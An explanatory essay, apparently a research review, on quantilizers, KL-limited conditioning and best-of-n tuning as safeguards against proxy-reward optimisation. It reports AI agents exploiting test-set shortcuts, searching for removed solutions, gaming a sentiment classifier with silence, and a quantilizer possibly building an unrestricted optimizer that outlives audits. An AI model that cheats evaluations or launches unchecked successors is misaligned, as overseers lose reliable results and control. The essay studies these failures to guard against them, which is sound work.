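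One hypothesis is that the person always behaves normally. Another is that the person behaves normally until some unprecedented event, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weight. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it keeps about a millionth of the weight of the first. As data accumulates, some of these events happen, but simple unprecedented ones remain. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

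A system trained to maximize reward under a KL limit can exploit this, because switching completely to the second hypothesis adds at most about 20 bits (14 nats) of KL, however long the system then goes on maximizing. A moderate success condition is much less vulnerable. A top-5% condition on the whole trajectory could raise the probability of the switch from one in a million to at most one in 50,000. The switch could dominate only if q were close to one in a million.

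Ordinary training can also leave larger errors. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the network gives it a probability of 1%. This error worsens the network's predictions by only 0.01 nats on average, so training does little to remove it. Conditioning on the top 5% of outcomes could then raise the action's probability to 20%.

The paper tests part of the theory with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, which generates both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second system learns to choose the teacher's words and receives reward when a sentiment classifier rates the student's replies as positive. Its KL divergence from Mixtral is limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the system learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward.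 Starting the silence used much of the allowed KL, but continuing it added very little, because Mixtral assigns high probability to a pattern continuing once it has begun. With the 10-nat limit, the system did this only part of the time.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to conditioning on about the top one in 22,000 outcomes. The paper calls it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations would contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat system's 89% of the time. The researchers did seven training runs and discarded one because it had learned too little. The experiment shows that a small budget can be enough to reach inhuman behavior when the starting point is a learned imitator, but the systems were too weak to test the theorem's prediction about near-optimal strategies.

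The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would. Conditioning it on a success with probability q would then make no trajectory more than 1/q times as likely as it would be from the person, which is the guarantee operators want. Its requests for help also become rare over time. But the imitator is impossible to compute exactly, and nobody knows a practical approximation, so the paper has no experiments with it.

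### How often current models cheat

An operator today would probably start from a model that has already had reinforcement learning, so its ordinary behavior includes whatever earlier training rewarded. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often such models take an available shortcut in *BAITBENCH*. They gave seven AI agents small data-analysis tasks and told them to get the best score on a public test set. In one task, each row of data belonged to a user or device that appeared in both the training data and the test set. An honest solution learns the general pattern, but an agent could score higher by looking up each user's average, which is useless for new users. They kept a hidden test set of new users to expose the difference.

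Two language models acting as judges classified 57.1% of the runs as exploits. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments at all, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding an instruction against such shortcuts lowered the average only from 60.2% to 54.0%. A third judge, from a different developer than any of the agents, gave a similar overall rate of 59.5%.

If a task had an exploit rate of 57.1% and every exploit outscored every honest run, sampling from the top half of runs would select only exploits. Best-of-n would do almost as badly, since the best of four runs would be an exploit 97% of the time. No choice of q can fix this, because even imitating the base distribution would produce exploits more often than not.

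Prasad and colleagues designed their tasks to contain an easy shortcut, so their figure isn't a rate for AI work in general. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Even at 13.9%, exploits would fill the top 10% if they all ranked first.

The rate of cheating also changes with the difficulty of the task. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding agents problems from large open-source projects after removing the solutions from the project history. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. These searches were rare on easy problems and concentrated on the hardest ones. They failed because the solutions had been removed. Where a solution can be found, difficulty would increase the share of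 cheats among successes, because agents would solve fewer problems honestly and try to cheat more often. If an agent solves an easy problem honestly 80% of the time and cheats successfully 0.1% of the time, about one success in 800 is a cheat. If it solves a hard problem honestly 1% of the time and cheats successfully 5% of the time, five successes in six are cheats.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. How cheating is counted can greatly change a measured score. METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though METR regards neither number as robust.

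Operators can try to clean the base distribution before conditioning on success. In *BAITBENCH*, most agents showed in the large majority of their cheating runs that they had recognized the problem, for instance by naming the shortcut, so a program that reads the transcripts might catch many of these runs. If it removed 90% of the exploits and no honest runs, the exploit rate would fall from 57.1% to about 12%. That would make imitation far safer, but a top-10% condition could still select only exploits. Cleaning must reduce the exploit rate well below q before moderate conditioning becomes safe.

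### How much selection a quantilizer provides

Even if the base distribution is clean enough, a moderate condition may not achieve anything useful. One bit of selection halves the range of possibilities, so a condition that keeps the top fraction q provides log₂(1/q) bits, which is 4.3 bits for the top 5%, 6.6 for the top 1% and about 20 for the top millionth. Jermyn objects that this is very little selection for the computing power it takes. An operator who samples from an ordinary model until one answer reaches the top fraction q needs 1/q attempts on average, so each extra bit doubles the number of attempts. He suspects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the computing power.

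A model trained on score labels, or on filtered answers as a comment on Jermyn's essay suggests, avoids most of that burden, but its training data must contain enough successes to learn from.

Bits measure how strongly the operator selects, not how useful the result is. In the key-and-door experiment by Chen and colleagues, five bits were enough to turn random movement into reliable success because the random runs already contained the right behavior. When quality follows a normal distribution, going from the top 10% to the top 0.1% takes three times as many bits but doesn't quite double the improvement.

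The objection is therefore strongest for work that people almost never produce. If a correct proof had a base probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, finding it would take 100 bits of optimization, and hidden harm could grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ without violating the guarantee. A quantilizer can make occasional good work reliable, but it can't safely produce work that is this rare in the base distribution.

A related criticism holds that a quantilizer is no better than a perfect maximizer that can output only a few bits. With 20 bits, a maximizer can pick any one of about a million strategies, and the best of a million random strategies is roughly in the top millionth. Conversely, if the base distribution favors strategies with short descriptions, a 20-bit strategy has a probability of around one in a million, so a quantilizer with a somewhat smaller q will select it or something that scores as well.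 This is a problem for a base distribution of short programs. Human behavior is different because people almost never carry out some plans that are easy to describe. The idealized imitator falls between the two, since it gives extra probability to simple behavior in new situations.

### Systems that build other systems

Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection. If a quantilizer modifies itself or builds another agent, nothing in its design favors a successor that also quantilizes, and a maximizer would often get a higher score.

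In principle, the guarantee covers building a maximizer, because that is a behavior in the base distribution and conditioning can multiply its probability by at most 1/q. If hidden cost includes everything the maximizer later does, Taylor's limit applies to that too. The earlier defense of quantilizers relied on people rarely handing decisions to a maximizer. That defense is weaker when the base distribution comes from an AI agent whose ordinary work includes training other models to get high scores. If one ordinary run in 200 started an unrestricted optimizer, and those runs scored highest, they would make up 10% of the top 5% and all of the top 0.5%.

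An audit could easily miss the resulting harm if the operator inspects each run when it ends, because a successor may still be running and do harm later. The measured average harm for ordinary behavior would then be too low, and so would the limit calculated from it. A successor that does quantilize may also weaken the protection. If it takes the top 5% of what the first system produces, its behavior can be 400 times as likely as under the original base distribution, as with two rounds of retraining. Operators can reduce both risks by denying the system permission to train or launch other systems, which doesn't depend on the system choosing a mild successor.

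## Choosing how strongly to condition

An operator with a reasonably clean base distribution still has to pick a value of q. If hidden costs are never negative, Taylor's guarantee turns the choice into a calculation. The operator chooses the q that maximizes the guaranteed true value,

E_Q[U] − k / q

where E_Q[U] is the average score after conditioning and k limits the average hidden cost of ordinary behavior.

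### Taylor's guarantee as a rule for q

Whenever the largest probability ratio, 1/q, increases by one, the possible hidden cost increases by k. Tightening the condition is therefore worthwhile as long as each such increase adds more than k to the average score. At the best q,

E_D[max(U − M, 0)] = k

where M is the score threshold. The left-hand side is the average amount by which ordinary runs exceed the threshold, with runs below it counted as zero. It follows that the guaranteed true value at the best q equals M. A run belongs in the selected group if its own score is higher than the value the group guarantees. In the courier company's records, the guarantee at q = 0.05 is 142.3 deliveries, so shifts with 145 scans belong in the group and shifts with 100 don't.

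The table below applies the rule to scores that follow a standard normal distribution.

| k | Best q | Average score | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 3.62 | 3.36 |

To use the rule, the operator needs the distribution of proxy scores and a value for k. The distribution comes from ordinary runs, but k is much harder to get because it has to be in the same units as the score. Someone must decide, for example, how many scans a lost delivery of medicine is worth.

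Underestimating k is worse than overestimating it. Suppose k is really 0.01 but the operator believes it is 0.001 and sets q at 0.33%. The guarantee drops from 1.94 to about zero, which is no better than plain imitation. If k is really 0.001 but the operator believes it is 0.01, they set q at 2.6% instead of 0.33%, and the guarantee drops only from 2.72 to 2.28. An operator who is unsure should therefore assume a larger k. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the operator shouldn't run the system.

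### What clean samples can establish

The obvious way to estimate k is to inspect ordinary runs. If an exploit has probability p, the chance that N independent runs contain no exploit is (1 − p)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−pN). This is 5% when pN is 3. An operator who finds no exploit in N runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/N. Conditioning multiplies this by at most 1/q, so

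probability of an exploit after conditioning ≤ 3 / (N × q)

To keep exploits below 1%, the operator needs 3 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 30,000 clean samples at q = 1%, 3,000 at q = 10%, and 300,000 at q = 0.1%.

Only the runs that meet the success condition, about 300 of the 30,000, need to be inspected, because no others can appear after conditioning. Finding no exploit among those 300 gives the same limit of 1%. All 30,000 runs still have to be produced, and the result doesn't carry over to a looser condition, which would admit runs that nobody has checked.

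To turn an upper bound on the probability of exploits into a value for k, the operator also needs an upper bound on how much hidden harm one run can cause. If only exploits cause hidden harm, and none causes more than L, then k is at most 3L/N. With L = 10, establishing the four values of k in the table would take 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 clean samples. If the hidden harm is unbounded, the operator can't bound k with any number of clean samples.

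The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every exploit they see. If they independently recognize each one with probability d, the limit on p rises to 3/(N × d). At d = 10%, they would need 300,000 samples instead of 30,000. Inspectors may be unable to recognize some exploits at all, and a larger N doesn't help with those. This is a particular danger near the top of the ranking, because an exploit gets a high score by fooling the scoring program, and an inspector who relies on the same evidence will probably be fooled too. An auditor who reads only the courier company's scan logs would pass the fraudulent shift every time, but would catch it by telephoning the customers.

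The samples also have to come from the situations the system will face. Agents cheat more often on hard tasks, so thirty thousand clean runs on easy tasks are weak evidence that the system won't cheat on hard ones.

### Deriving the strength from the quality of the score

Gillen (2023) objects in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* that operators don't know the hidden cost or how much of it is too much. Gillen proposes measuring how well the proxy predicts true value and using the result to set the strength of selection.

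In this design, the proxy assigns each policy a probability density over possible true values between 0 and 1. If the true value is v, the proxy's loss is −log(density at v), which is high when the density at v is low. Someone then has to show that the loss averages at most B across the base distribution. Such a limit on a model's average error on new data is called a generalization bound. The simplest way to get one is to hold back some labeled examples during training, measure the average loss on them and add a margin for sampling error. Bounds derived from theory don't need held-back data but can be loose. Gillen cites one that puts a handwritten-digit classifier's error at no more than about 16%, when its true error is estimated to be 1.8%.

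The rest of the argument resembles Taylor's. Let C be a constant large enough that the loss plus C is never negative. After conditioning, the average of the loss plus C is at most (B + C)/q. The method chooses the distribution over policies with the highest average true value in the worst case, across all assignments of true values to policies that satisfy this limit. A better proxy has a smaller B, which allows stronger selection.

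Gillen acknowledges that Taylor proved a very similar result for a simpler measure of the proxy's quality. The essay mainly adds a procedure for finding the number, which depends on trustworthy labels as much as the sampling test does. An exploit that fools the people who label the held-back examples also makes B look smaller than it is.

The margin for sampling error can also be large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard choice, adds about 1.22 × L/√N at 95% confidence when each loss lies between 0 and L. For 30,000 samples and L = 10, the margin is 0.07, compared with the limit of 0.001 that counting exploits gave for the same number of samples. In the normal example, a k of 0.07 would raise the best q from 0.33% to 14%. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit L unless the designer prevents the proxy's density from falling too close to zero.

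One commenter on the essay pointed out that almost every way of restraining optimization, including a KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. Proving a method optimal therefore does little to support it unless the worst case resembles the danger the operator faces. Gillen agreed, and argued that avoiding selection for overestimates is the problem designers want to solve.

Another commenter worried that operators would always be tempted to optimize slightly more, because each small step does little damage until one crosses a threshold. Gillen thought a derived q would be somewhat less tempting to change than one set by hand. That seems right, but an operator under pressure can also find reasons to revise B.

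### Cutting off the highest scores

Altair's question about leaving out the most extreme scores has a different answer in this setting. Gillen notes that if the operator knows only the average distance between the proxy and the true value, the best distribution is always a quantilizer. With the logarithmic loss, the best distribution sometimes excludes the highest-scoring policies because the proxy's estimates for them are too noisy.

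A rough calculation with normal distributions shows why. Suppose the proxy estimates one policy's value at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and another's at 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For either policy, a true value two standard deviations below the estimate adds 2 nats to the loss. That true value is 0.3 for the first policy and 0.76 for the second. The loss limit therefore allows a much worse outcome with the first policy, even though its estimate is higher.

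An operator who knows the exact distributions of the true value and the error can calculate which score is best to request. In the earlier example with power-law errors, where true values range from 0 to 1, runs that score 1.1 have an average true value of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the best top fraction. Runs that score 2 average only 0.71, because their scores must include a large error. The operator should therefore request a score of about 1.1.

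But this answer depends heavily on what the operator believes about the true value. If true values actually ranged from 0 to 2, runs that scored 2.1 would have an average true value of 1.95, while runs that scored 1.1 would still average 0.95. Requesting a score of 1.1 would then fail to produce the best behavior.

### Tuning best-of-n, and choosing pessimistically

Operators who use best-of-n sampling can choose n with the help of trusted labels. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score, written as a number from 0 to 1, and let v(u) be the average true value of answers at that percentile. With continuous scores, the average true value of the answer that best-of-n selects is

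∫₀¹ v(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du

One labeled set of ordinary answers is enough to estimate v(u), and the formula then gives the result for any n without generating more answers.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting for best-of-n and related methods. One of these, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of attempts at random from a Poisson distribution, so its strength can vary continuously, whereas n in best-of-n has to be a whole number. For uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson comes very close to exponential weighting. The paper reports that tuned methods did significantly better than standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

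Of 1,000 labeled answers, only about ten are in the top 1%, yet best-of-100 usually selects an answer from that group. In the earlier example, where honest scores are exact but one trajectory in 10,000 is an exploit with a true value of −10, the best n is about 250. A set of 1,000 labeled answers has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. The estimated true value would then keep rising with n, even though the actual average at n = 10,000 would be about −4.9. Tuning can find the right n when errors are common enough to show up in the labels, as they were in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

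Pessimistic selection subtracts an allowance for error that grows as behavior moves away from the base distribution. The chi-squared limit on hidden cost supplies one such allowance. If the score's errors average zero across ordinary behavior and have a standard deviation of s, a top-fraction condition guarantees an average true value of at least

E_Q[U] − s × √(1/q − 1)

Unlike k/q, this formula allows for errors in both directions, so it suits learned reward models better. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, s = 0.1 gives a best q of about 2% and a guaranteed value of 1.72, while s = 0.5 gives a best q of about 24% and a guaranteed value of 0.41. At s = 1, where the errors may vary as much as the scores, the best choice is plain imitation.

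Rare exploits undermine this rule too. In the example with one exploit in 10,000, s is 0.15, and all of it comes from the exploit. An operator whose labeled samples happened to include no exploit would estimate s at zero and choose the strongest condition available.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop training on a flawed reward. It covers tasks with a finite number of situations and actions. A policy corresponds to a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward is a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's total reward.

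Because rewards are lists of numbers, they can be treated as directions in space, with an angle between any two. Karwowski and colleagues first remove the parts of a reward that no policy can affect. An angle of zero then means that the proxy and the true reward rank all policies in the same order. Suppose the operator knows that the angle is at most θ, and consider a small training step at an angle α to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward points θ further away. The step still increases it if α + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as

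cos α > sin θ

The left-hand side is the step's gain in proxy reward as a share of the largest possible gain for a change of that size. Training can continue until this share falls to 17% if θ is 10 degrees, but has to stop at 71% if θ is 45 degrees.

The researchers tested the rule on grid worlds and other small tasks with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of task. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. If the operator sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as training without a stopping rule.

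Taylor's rule also stops when the extra score becomes too small to justify the extra departure from ordinary behavior. But k depends only on ordinary behavior, while θ also depends on rewards in situations that ordinary behavior never reaches. Sampling ordinary runs can't bound the errors in those situations. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to produce the proxy.

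### Measuring how far the policy moved

Once the operator has chosen a condition and trained the model, Russo's identity offers a check on how much the policy changed. The operator sets aside some successful runs from the base policy and calculates, for each situation s along them,

δ(s) = Σ_a (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s)

Here π₀ is the base policy and π₊ is the conditioned policy. Adding up δ(s) over each run and averaging across runs gives the chi-squared divergence, and therefore the first-order improvement. The sum inside δ(s) has to include every possible action, because the actions recorded in successful runs are a biased sample of what the base policy would do.

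The measurement can show whether a trained network is conditioning about as strongly as the operator asked. For a top-5% condition on whole trajectories, the reading should be 19. A reading of 2 would mean the model is barely responding to the condition, and a reading of 60 would mean it has moved much further than intended. Russo leaves open how useful the measurement is in realistic training. When outcomes depend on chance, the measurement can miss large changes in the model's behavior in situations that successful runs rarely reach.

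The reading can't show whether the definition of success is flawed. In the courier records, the condition "at least 145 scans" gives a reading of 19, and a sound condition that selected only the 49 fast, honest shifts would give 19.4. If the company asked for 300 scans, the chance of meeting the condition would rise from one in 1,000 to certainty, giving a reading of 999, and average deliveries would fall to 10.

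To tell these cases apart, the company would have to measure how well its success condition matches true value, using delivery figures that don't come from the drivers' scanners.
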